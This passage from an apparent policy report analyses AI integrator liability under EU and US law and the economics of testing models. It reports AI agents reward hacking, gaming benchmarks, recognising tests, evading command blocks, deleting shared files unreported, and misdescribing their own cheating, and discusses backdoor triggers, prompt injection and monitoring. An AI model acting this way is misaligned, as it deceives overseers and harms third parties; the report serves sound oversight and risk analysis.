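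In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains that these duties began to apply in August 2025 but that the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Office has since asked several companies for information. An integrator that thinks a developer has broken the rules can complain to the Office, but the Act does not give the integrator a claim for damages.

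What a company knew affects fines. The Commission may fine the developer of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach, so it cannot fine a developer that took proper care. For most other breaches, national authorities consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently when deciding whether to fine it and how much. The founder's reasonable ignorance would help her under the Act, but at the authorities' discretion and not as a defence.

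The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU regulation on the security of digital products, comes closest to setting how careful integrators must be about parts they did not make. It covers hardware, software and the associated remote data processing, under the definition reproduced in SpringLex (2024). Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. This duty expressly extends to free and open-source components that are not supplied commercially. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains it and deal with the problem.

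The Act fits hazardous AI capabilities imperfectly, because its drafters were mainly thinking of components that let attackers into a product, whereas the maintenance agent's model does the attacking. But the Act's basic requirements also include minimising a product's harm to the availability of services that other devices or networks provide, and this would apply to the frozen heating controls. A founder who downloaded the model from an anonymous uploader without checking it would struggle to show due diligence. One who checked the source, read the known vulnerabilities and tested the agent would have a good case, even if she missed something. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026.

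### The directive the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped both individuals and companies like the supplier bring claims that depend on fault. In some cases, judges could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. This would have made it easier to hold careless integrators liable without extending liability to innocent ones. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

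The break-in at Hugging Face revived the argument. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over liability when the European Parliament debated AI rules on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a new liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

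The best-known argument on each side misses part of the law. Van Sparrentak's comparison already describes the Product Liability Directive, which will treat a software maker much like a charger maker when a person is hurt. Europe lacks a rule for companies that suffer losses and for harm that happens before a product reaches anyone. Both gaps affected Hugging Face, a company harmed during an OpenAI test. Kokalari's answer leaves out compensation. Regulators can fine a developer under the AI Act, but the money goes to the public purse, and neither a fine nor a filing duty pays for a supplier's repairs.

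The disagreement is not strictly between left and right. Uuk lists Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's political group, among those who see gaps in the legislation, and Voss has also criticised how the Commission enforces the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, has repeatedly said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Only the Commission can formally propose new legislation, and it has not done so.

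Stanciuc also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Integrators have reason to be wary of this criterion, because whether the framework covered the 20-person firm would depend on an ability the firm had failed to notice.

### Colorado and California

American states have passed narrower laws. Colorado replaced its earlier AI statute with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. An agent that repairs computers makes no such decisions, so the law does not help the supplier. It is still relevant as one of the few enacted attempts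 to divide responsibility along an AI supply chain.

Suppose a small firm builds a tool for screening job applications on a general-purpose model and sells it to a hospital in Denver. The tool ranks older nurses lower, and one of them sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The court has to divide fault between the hospital, as deployer, and the integrator, as developer. The statute does not itself make either liable for the other's share. It voids clauses that would indemnify either party for its own contribution to the discrimination, but both may buy insurance.

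The company that trained the model may fall outside the statute altogether. A component's maker is not a "developer" under the statute if another company builds the component into a decision system without the maker's actual knowledge. The maker could therefore know everything about its model's biases and still be exempt, as long as it did not know about that use. The integrator gets no matching exemption for ignorance of the model. It can only argue that its ignorance reduces its share of the fault.

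Developers must in return give integrators a description of harmful uses, limitations and risks, but again only those the developer knows about. A screening company that never tested for age bias therefore has less to disclose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this duty, and until 2030 must usually give violators 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. A company that broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly can lose that grace period. Integrators who did not know they were breaking the rules therefore usually get time to comply, which is sensible in a law about paperwork.

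California's law covers a broader subject but has a narrower effect. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, a ban that features in the September lawsuit against OpenAI. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The text, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of anyone else.

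So the founder cannot defend herself by saying that the agent chose to break in, but she can argue that nobody in her position could have foreseen that it would. The two arguments rest on much the same evidence, and a good lawyer will turn the first into the second. The rule still removes the defense that would have let her win without discussing her own conduct. Once she argues foreseeability, the supplier can ask what she read, what she tested and why the agent could reach outside machines. She can also blame the developer for hiding a test result, which may reduce her share of the liability. The new section does not change California's existing standard, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care.

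### Proposals that are not law

The strictest current proposal is New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607. It would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for damages even if they had exercised all reasonable care, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. It would apply to businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available, as well as to their developers. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, wrote the model bill behind it. The bill was introduced on 5 October 2026 and a first committee approved it on 19 October, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. In mid-November it was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, and it still needed votes in both chambers and the governor's signature.

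The bill would catch some integrators and miss others because its duty is to prevent injury to a *user*. A furniture shop whose customer-service assistant gives dangerous advice about anchoring a wardrobe would have to pay, however carefully it had chosen and tested the assistant. The 20-person firm's agent is more dangerous, but the bill would miss the firm because the injured supplier was never the agent's user, and the agent may not be a chatbot.

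A second New Jersey bill, A5090, would impose a $20,000 civil penalty on generative AI platforms each time they failed to prevent certain kinds of harmful conduct. Unlike A5607, it would give a defence to companies that made reasonable efforts. Together, the two bills follow the pattern that much of the older case law suggests, in which companies owe compensation regardless of care but face the larger penalty only if they did not take care. The pattern may be accidental, since the bills have separate origins, and A5607 also has its own penalty of $5,000 per violation.

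On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The supplier is such a third party, but it would still have to find a developer to sue. The bill's effect would depend largely on how the final version defined "developer". If fine-tuning made a company a developer, the 20-person firm could become the defendant. If not, the bill might draw claims away from integrators, including those that had been careless with permissions. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

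A week earlier, on 30 September, senators from both parties had called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them or agents go rogue. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that this would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks. The plan would cover integrators as users. Their criminal liability would depend heavily on the statute's wording about the defendant's state of mind. If the statute omitted any such wording, the usual presumption of *mens rea* would probably protect an honest founder. If Congress expressly removed the requirement and attached prison terms, a court could jail her for a danger she had looked for and missed.

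The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Standard | Does ignorance help the integrator? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Damages for defective products without proof of fault; human claimants only | Only if it proves that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect | Adopted; applies to products new to the market from 9 December 2026 |
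| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Regulatory duties on providers, backed by fines | Not in deciding who is a provider; may avoid or reduce a fine | In force, but these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers must inform companies that build on their models | Gives it information; exempts many free open-source models | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
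| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Due diligence over third-party components, backed by fines | Yes, if it checked the component properly | In force; main duties start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Easier proof in claims based on fault | Would have helped only those without fault | Withdrawn in 2025; some members of Parliament want it back |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Fault divided between developer and deployer in discrimination claims | May reduce its share of fault; a knowing breach of the disclosure duties can cost it the chance to correct them | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
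| California Civil Code section 1714.46 | Bars the defence that AI caused the harm autonomously | Yes, where the claim requires foreseeable harm and nobody could have foreseen it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Damages for injured chatbot users despite all reasonable care | No | Bill; passed one Assembly committee |
| New Jersey A5090 | Civil penalties with a reasonable-efforts defence | Yes, if it made reasonable efforts | Bill in committee |
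| CLAIM Act | Easier claims by third parties against AI developers | Depends on whether the integrator counts as a developer | Draft |
| Senate push of 30 September | Civil and criminal liability for makers and users | Depends on the state of mind that a statute would require | Proposal |

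## What an integrator can find out before and after deployment

A Canadian court would excuse the 20-person firm if it had taken all reasonable care, and the new EU directive would excuse it only if nobody could have found the defect. Both excuses depend on how much a firm can learn about a model and how much that costs.

### How testers look for an ability

To find out whether a model can break into computers, a tester builds practice targets, such as small networks with known flaws, and hides a piece of text called a flag where only an intruder could reach it. She gives the model the tools an attacker would use and tells it to find the flag. She lets it try many times, because a model that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. She counts the flags and reads the logs to see how the model got them.

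Reading the logs can change a test's result considerably. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from files that belonged to the testing system. Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST, for example, found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

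So a published pass rate can overstate how well a model hacks, but the founder should probably worry more about the cheating itself. A model that gets stuck and searches files outside its task is behaving much like the maintenance agent that broke into the supplier's system. A hacking test shows whether a model can break in when told to. To learn whether it would do so unasked, a tester needs something like the earlier test with the locked machine.

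### Why a test can miss the danger

A capable model can perform poorly when a tester prompts it badly. "Hack this server" may produce a refusal or a feeble attempt, while a page of instructions with a worked example may get the same model to break in. In the Dreadnode study, stricter wording cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. A firm that tests with one prompt and sells with another has therefore tested something slightly different from its product. Computing power matters too. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly improve through techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. A tester who runs the model on a low-compute setting may miss an ability that a customer could get by paying for a higher one.

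Tests that omit a tool the model will have in deployment cause similar errors, even when the tool looks harmless. The firm's agent reads customers' log files, which sometimes contain passwords. A model with mediocre hacking skills could use one to log in without hacking anything. A test network whose logs contain no passwords would not reveal this.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from an institute that campaigns on AI risk, describes a finding by Anthropic that its Claude Opus 4.6 model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found and decoded the answers online. A model that can identify a benchmark could also behave well in a test and badly on a customer's machines, though the finding does not prove that one would. The firm's mock network would be easy to recognise as a test if it had three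 machines, an invented company name and logs that began that morning. A copy of a real customer's network would be more convincing, but it takes longer to build and needs the customer's permission.

Planted abilities are even harder to find. Suppose the stranger who altered the model chose a trigger of six ordinary words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10^24 possible triggers, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 30 billion years to test them all. A fingerprint check does not help either if the original publisher planted the ability.

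Even a well-designed test can miss rare behaviour. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* runs all look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the earlier invented figures, each installation had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a break-in. If an installation handles 500 repairs a year, that is one break-in per 500,000 repairs, and the firm would have to simulate about 1.5 million ordinary repairs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the agent breaks in one time out of 20 in the locked-machine test, 59 runs of that test give the same 95% chance. Thinking of the locked-machine test is harder than running it, and the founder could have taken the idea from the news after July 2026.

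Finally, a test of one agent may be a poor guide to how many agents behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models, some with a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

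These agents were cheating on tasks with automatic checks, which is very different from attacking a supplier. Still, if the firm tests one copy of its agent and then lets 400 copies share notes on how they solved difficult faults, it should not assume that the test result applies to the group. It can test a group of agents that share notes, or it can stop them from sharing notes.

### Access, skill and money

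The developer can examine the model most closely because it has the training data and every intermediate version. It can test a version that was never trained to refuse, and so find abilities that the finished product's safeguards would hide. But it cannot reproduce the conditions at the firm's customers, such as badly kept logs and old machines.

The bank can hire specialists and build a realistic copy of its own network. If it rents a hosted model, though, its testers may mistake the model's refusals for inability, and the developer may change the model between tests.

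The 20-person firm has better access than the bank in one way, because it downloaded the weights. It can run the model as often as it likes, nobody can change the model without the firm's knowledge, and an expert could train away the refusals to see what the model can do without them. But the firm has no such expert. An engineer who is good at installing updates can probably build the locked-machine test in a week for perhaps $4,000, but she probably couldn't judge how well the model would perform for a skilled attacker.

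An integrator could hire outside testers for the $30,000 assumed earlier, but their work would not match the developer's $2 million test. If 1,000 integrators shared the cost of the developer's test through the price of the model, each would pay $2,000. That would be worth the money only if the developer told them what it found.

### What developers publish

Much of what large developers publish is not what an integrator needs. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents explain how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. A founder who reads one learns very little about the model she has just downloaded.

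A system card, which a developer publishes with a particular model to describe its tests and their results, is more useful but still needs careful reading. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. The missing audit would hardly matter to an integrator deciding whether to worry. She would have learned from the card that the model was very good at hacking tasks, and an inflated score would have made her more cautious. The card would mislead her more if she relied on a low score, or if she took a score for skill as evidence of what the model does without being asked.

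Kierans and colleagues argue that developers disclose too little about how they test, so the developers themselves and evaluators under contract do most of the checking of safety claims. They call for more disclosure but do not measure how much there is now. They contrast AI with aviation software, whose makers must document and trace their work throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. An AI integrator cannot ask for such records. Few AI vendors even promise in their contracts that the product matches its documentation, as the TermScout figures showed.

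A small group's open-weight release may come with little more than benchmark scores, a licence and instructions for running the model, and EU law exempts many such developers from telling integrators more. The founder can still learn something from these documents. If they list scores for mathematics and programming but nothing about hacking, she knows that she has no information about hacking, and she cannot honestly act as if the model had been tested for it and found safe.

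### Choosing a model by its record

Independent tests are beginning to provide some of the missing information. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a design with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A maintenance agent could easily do the same.

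Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer's name is only a rough guide to a model's rate, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and its Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, which is a concern for the 20-person firm because it built its agent on an open-weight model.

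Suppose the firm's 400 customers need 200,000 repairs a year, and one repair in 100 offers the agent a tempting shortcut. If the published rates carried over to these repairs, the best model would take the shortcut 16 times a year and the worst 1,256 times. The founder could get most of the reduction from 1,256 to 16 by reading a free web page and paying for a different model.

The rates may not carry over, however. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the founder should ignore small differences. Faisal also reports that the ranking changes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to these attacks, while attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases. The maintenance agent reads logs that strangers can write to,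 so the founder would need to compare both scores. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers, a conflict of interest that it manages under a written policy.

The tracker cannot help a firm that launched before December 2026 or uses an untested version fine-tuned by a stranger. Sixteen shortcuts a year is still too many if one of them might lead to a $5 million break-in.

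### Restrictions, logs and warnings

A firm can limit what the agent reaches without understanding the model, but it needs a real barrier because instructions are not enough. Under the harshest instructions in the Dreadnode study, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, eight models still cheated, and a larger share of the cheating involved probing the testing system. Blocking single commands can also fail. MIRI reports that when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, agents tried to get round the block with other commands. The founder should put the block in the network, where the agent cannot change it, and she can test it in an afternoon by trying to reach a forbidden machine herself.

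After launch, logs are the best evidence of what an agent has done, and much better than the agent's own account. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes hacking tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. All five models took banned shortcuts, and when testers asked about this afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute had another model read the complete record of each attempt and flag the cheating. It checked this monitor against examples people had found by hand, and warns that its figures are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

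The firm could use a cheap model to read its own logs in the same way every night. If the firm stored the logs where the agent could not alter them, this would catch obvious cases, such as an agent scanning machines unrelated to the repair.

The founder can also learn from other people's experience for free. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports by users of misbehaving agents, mostly from discussion sites for programmers. An automatic classifier labelled 237 of them as unauthorised access and 121 as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble, so the collection cannot show how often any model misbehaves. Still, users have reported agents doing what she assumed hers would never do, which is a good reason to run the locked-machine test.

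A warning is useful only if the firm can act on it. If the agent runs on the firm's own servers, the founder can withdraw it in minutes. If customers have installed their own copies, she can withdraw those only if she built in a way to switch them off. She has to make that decision before launch, when she knows least about the agent's risks.

### The theft from Binance

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how a company's own AI tool can expose it even when the model's abilities don't matter. Binance deployed the tool and decided what it could access, regardless of who trained the model.

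*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that handles Binance's digital wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who he worked with. In September a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a script against the service that approves transfers and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes before moving on to others.

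The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs a security company. Segal thinks the new element was that the victim had AI. He says "none of it required a model" about the attackers' other steps, which included exploiting an over-broad permission to deploy software.

Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said in late November that the company had loosened some permissions during that year's push to adopt AI and would tighten them again (EconoTimes, *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*, 2026). She has also said that giving internal AI tools too much access may have contributed to the theft, but nobody has established the final technical cause, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026).

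If she is right, even the most thorough capability test would not have warned Binance, because the attackers could use the tool's access without relying on any talent for hacking. Binance could have found the weakness by listing what the tool could reach. This takes little effort, yet a large company with a long-standing policy of keeping its departments separate apparently did not do it well enough. A 20-person firm with one product has far fewer permissions to list.

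The case also shows how a company can respond too narrowly to a warning. Binance dealt with the infected computer in June, but the attackers kept the information they had taken from it. After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. It is now setting up isolated environments on company devices and has invited three outside firms to audit it. Segal's free alternative is to run unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that one can delete afterwards.

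Segal also points out that an engineer who suspects a job interview infected his laptop has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting that he was looking for another job. Segal would have employers promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting this. He has no information that it happened at Binance. But InternetUA reports that when Binance later tested its staff with simulated attacks, it gave serious warnings to the seven who failed and told them they could lose their jobs if they failed again. That may make people more careful about what they click, but it may also make them slower to admit mistakes. An integrator likewise needs its engineers to report anything strange they see an agent do.

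### What each kind of ignorance costs to cure

The table applies this to the 20-person firm. The costs are rough, and the dollar figures are the invented ones from the running example.

| What the founder does not know | What would tell her | Cost to her firm |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Its settings, and an attempt to reach a forbidden machine | A few hours |
| Whether the file is the one the publisher released | A fingerprint check | A few minutes |
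| What others already know about the model | Documentation, independent test results, incident reports | A day, then perhaps an hour a month |
| Whether the agent breaks in when a repair is blocked | Repeated runs on a mock network | About $4,000, or $30,000 with outside testers |
| How well the model hacks when experts push it | Specialist tests without safeguards | About $2 million, so realistic only for the developer and perhaps the bank |
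| What the developer found and kept secret | The developer's answer, or a repeat of its test | Nothing if the developer answers truthfully, otherwise up to $2 million |
| Whether the model has a planted ability with a secret trigger | No dependable test | She cannot buy the answer |
| Whether it has an ability that nobody has thought of | Nothing before it appears | She cannot buy the answer |

Blocking access to outside machines would have prevented the break-in, and the founder could have seen the need for it by learning only what the first row describes. Her ignorance of the model is therefore a weaker excuse than it sounds, at least for a product that can work without that access. The bank's payments agent can't, so the bank depends more on the expensive tests, but it also has more money to pay for them.

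Deployment may suddenly reveal a hazard that no earlier test could have found. For example, a planted trigger might go off on a customer's machine and leave an entry in the log. From then on, the firm can find out about it just by reading that entry.

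## How liability rules change the incentive to find out

Reading a log costs the founder almost nothing, but an intrusion test costs $30,000. She will compare that price with what the test would save her, which depends on who pays after a break-in. Economists have studied this comparison since the early 1990s, starting from an older model of accidents in which the injurer already knows the risk.

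### The accident model

Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives the example of an accident that causes a loss of 100 and becomes less likely as the injurer spends more on care.

| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected loss | 15 | 10 | 8 |
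| Spending on care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Loss and spending together | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Society does best with moderate care. High care prevents more accidents, but the extra step costs 3 and saves only 2.

Let *x* be the amount spent on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. The aim is to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and *x*\* is the spending that does this. If a firm can vary its spending smoothly, then at *x*\* one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

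Under strict liability, the firm pays for its care and for every accident. Its expected cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which it minimizes by choosing *x*\*. Under negligence, suppose courts treat *x*\* as reasonable care. A firm that spends *x*\* owes nothing for accidents, so it has no reason to spend more. A firm that spends less must also pay for accidents, which raises its total expected cost above *x*\*. In the table, a firm that takes no care expects to lose 15, while moderate care would cost it 3.

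Strict liability and negligence lead firms to take the same care, but Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for accidents* that only negligence requires a court to determine how much care was best and how much the firm took.

The result holds for a firm that knows *p*(*x*), can pay *h*, always faces a claim when it does harm, and is risk-neutral, meaning it considers a 10% chance of losing $100,000 and a certain loss of $10,000 equally bad. The 20-person firm does not meet the first condition, because its founder does not know what her model can do, and it may not meet the others.

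### Paying to learn

These new invented figures cover the firm's whole business for one year. There is a 10% chance that the model has a tendency to break into other people's systems without instructions. If it does, the chance of a $5 million break-in is 20%. Restricting the agent cuts that chance to 2% and costs $200,000. This costs far more than the simple network block discussed earlier because many repairs here involve outside machines, and the firm must pay staff to approve each contact. A $30,000 test always finds the hazard if it exists and never raises a false alarm.

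The founder has three options, with these expected costs to society:

- ignoring the matter: 10% × 20% × $5 million = $100,000;
- restricting the agent without testing: $200,000 + (10% × 2% × $5 million) = $210,000;
- testing, then restricting only if the test finds the hazard: $30,000 + 10% × ($200,000 + 2% × $5 million) = $60,000.

Testing is the best option and would remain so at any price up to $70,000. Testing would waste money if restricting the agent cost only $1,000, because the founder could then restrict it without testing for a total of $11,000. A firm should pay for information only when the precaution is expensive enough to be worth avoiding.

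Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied whether risk-neutral, uninsured firms that care only about their own costs would learn as much about risk as society would want. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarise the answer. Under strict liability, such firms do learn that much and then take the right care. Under negligence, the result depends on whether the court looks at the decision to learn as well as the care that followed.

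The next table shows what each option costs the firm under five rules, assuming it can pay $5 million. The labels are plain-language versions of those in the economic literature.

| Rule | Ignore | Restrict without testing | Test first | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $210,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, where not testing is itself a fault | $100,000 | $210,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
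| Negligence, judged by what a test would have shown | $100,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm actually knew | $0 | $200,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Liability only with actual knowledge | $0 | $200,000 | $50,000 to $60,000 | No |

Under strict liability, the firm's costs equal society's. Under the next two rules, a firm that tests and acts on the result owes nothing for the remaining 2% risk, so testing costs it $10,000 less. The third rule is close to constructive knowledge.

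The fourth rule gives the founder a reason not to test, even though it sounds fair. Given only a 10% suspicion, restricting the agent would cost $200,000 to prevent $90,000 of expected harm, so a reasonable firm would not do it. A firm that never tests therefore meets the standard and owes nothing. If it tests, it has a 10% chance of learning something that obliges it to spend $200,000. The founder is therefore financially better off refusing the test, even if a customer offers to pay for it.

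An actual-knowledge rule has the same effect. The range in its last row depends on whether a firm that knows of the hazard and restricts the agent must still pay for the remaining accidents. As noted earlier, the doctrine of wilful blindness does not cover a suspicion this weak.

A rule that judges whether the firm acted reasonably given what it knew works better when suspicion is stronger. Suppose the founder has read enough reports about similar models to put the chance of a hazardous capability at 30%. Restricting the agent would now prevent $270,000 of expected harm at a cost of $200,000, so a reasonable firm would do it even without a test. This becomes true at a suspicion of about 22%. Testing first would cut her average cost to $90,000, so she would test. Under a rule that requires actual knowledge of the hazard, a 30% suspicion would not change her incentives.

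A firm may also test for reasons unrelated to the law. If a break-in would drive away customers worth $3 million to the firm, testing costs slightly less than not testing, even if the firm can never be held liable. A well-known company with a lot of repeat business might test under any of these rules, but a start-up with ten customers and little to lose probably would not.

### Too much inquiry

A negligence rule can also lead firms to seek too much information. In *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) considered firms that pay for advice about their liability before they act. They found that firms buy the right amount of advice under strict liability but too much under negligence.

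Suppose the test costs $75,000. Testing first would cost society $105,000 in total and ignoring the matter would cost $100,000, so society would do better without the test. But if courts treat the failure to test as a fault, the firm pays $95,000 for testing first and $100,000 for ignoring the matter, so it tests. The firm doesn't count the $10,000 of harm that remains even after careful testing and restriction, because the supplier bears that loss. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) used the same gap to explain why negligence lets firms do too much of a risky activity.

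A court could avoid this by asking whether the test was worth its price before blaming anyone for skipping it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call a version of this rule conditional negligence. It requires a judge to estimate how likely the hazard was before the accident, how much harm it could have done and what the precautions would have cost, while strict liability leaves that estimate to the firm.

Kaplow and Shavell also found that firms buy too much advice about the mistakes courts are likely to make, whichever rule applies. The founder might pay a lawyer $20,000 to learn that juries in one state rarely understand software. That knowledge could be valuable to her, but it would not prevent any break-ins.

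### A firm that cannot pay

The 20-person firm can pay only $500,000 of a $5 million loss. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) observed that an injurer treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Under strict liability, the firm's expected cost of ignoring the matter is therefore 10% × 20% × $500,000, or $10,000, so a $30,000 test is not worth buying.

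Even if the founder got the test for free, it would not help the supplier. If the test found the hazard, leaving the agent alone would expose the firm to a 20% chance of losing $500,000, an expected cost of $100,000. Restricting the agent would cost $200,000. On these figures, the founder would leave the agent alone.

Two conditions describe when a firm with limited assets will deal with a hazard it knows about. Let *c* be the cost of the precaution, *h* the harm from an accident, *w* the firm's assets, *p*₀ the chance of an accident without the precaution, and Δ*p* how much the precaution reduces that chance. Then min(*h*, *w*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

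- Under strict liability, the firm takes the precaution if *c* is at most Δ*p* × min(*h*, *w*).
- Under negligence, if a reasonable firm would take the precaution, this firm takes it if *c* is at most *p*₀ × min(*h*, *w*).

The second condition is easier to meet because a precaution removes liability altogether under negligence but only lowers the chance of paying under strict liability. With $500,000 in assets, the firm would spend at most $90,000 under strict liability and $100,000 under negligence, so it would not adopt the $200,000 restriction under either rule. For the restriction to be worthwhile, it would need assets of about $1.1 million under strict liability or $1 million under negligence.

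The difference between the two rules grows when the precaution is less effective. If restricting the agent cut the risk only from 20% to 10%, the restriction would still be worthwhile for society, but a firm would need $2 million in assets before strict liability gave it enough incentive to restrict the agent. Under negligence, it would still need only $1 million.

A firm must have more to lose before liability makes it test for a hazard than before liability makes it restrict a known one, because it pays for every test and usually finds nothing. In the original example, strict liability makes a firm test only if it has at least about $2.8 million in assets, while a negligence rule that treats not testing as a fault does so from $2.5 million. This is awkward for supporters of strict liability for small integrators, because a well-run negligence rule can prevent slightly more accidents among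 firms too poor to pay damages in full. Under that rule, however, victims get no compensation from a careful firm.

Economists disagree about how general the advantage is. Shavell treated care as effort, which does not use up the money available to a victim. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that if care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. If a firm spends $200,000 on restrictions and goes bankrupt anyway, the restrictions cost it nothing, because the $200,000 would otherwise have gone to the victim. This makes little difference in the running example, where the assets needed under strict liability fall from about $2.78 million to $2.75 million, still above the $2.5 million needed under negligence.

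Poor firms also sell products whose expected cost to society exceeds their earnings. Suppose the agent earns the firm $50,000 a year, but its expected cost to society is $60,000 even with testing. A solvent firm under strict liability would drop the product. A firm with $500,000 in assets expects to lose only $10,000 to claims, so it keeps selling the product untested.

### Insurance

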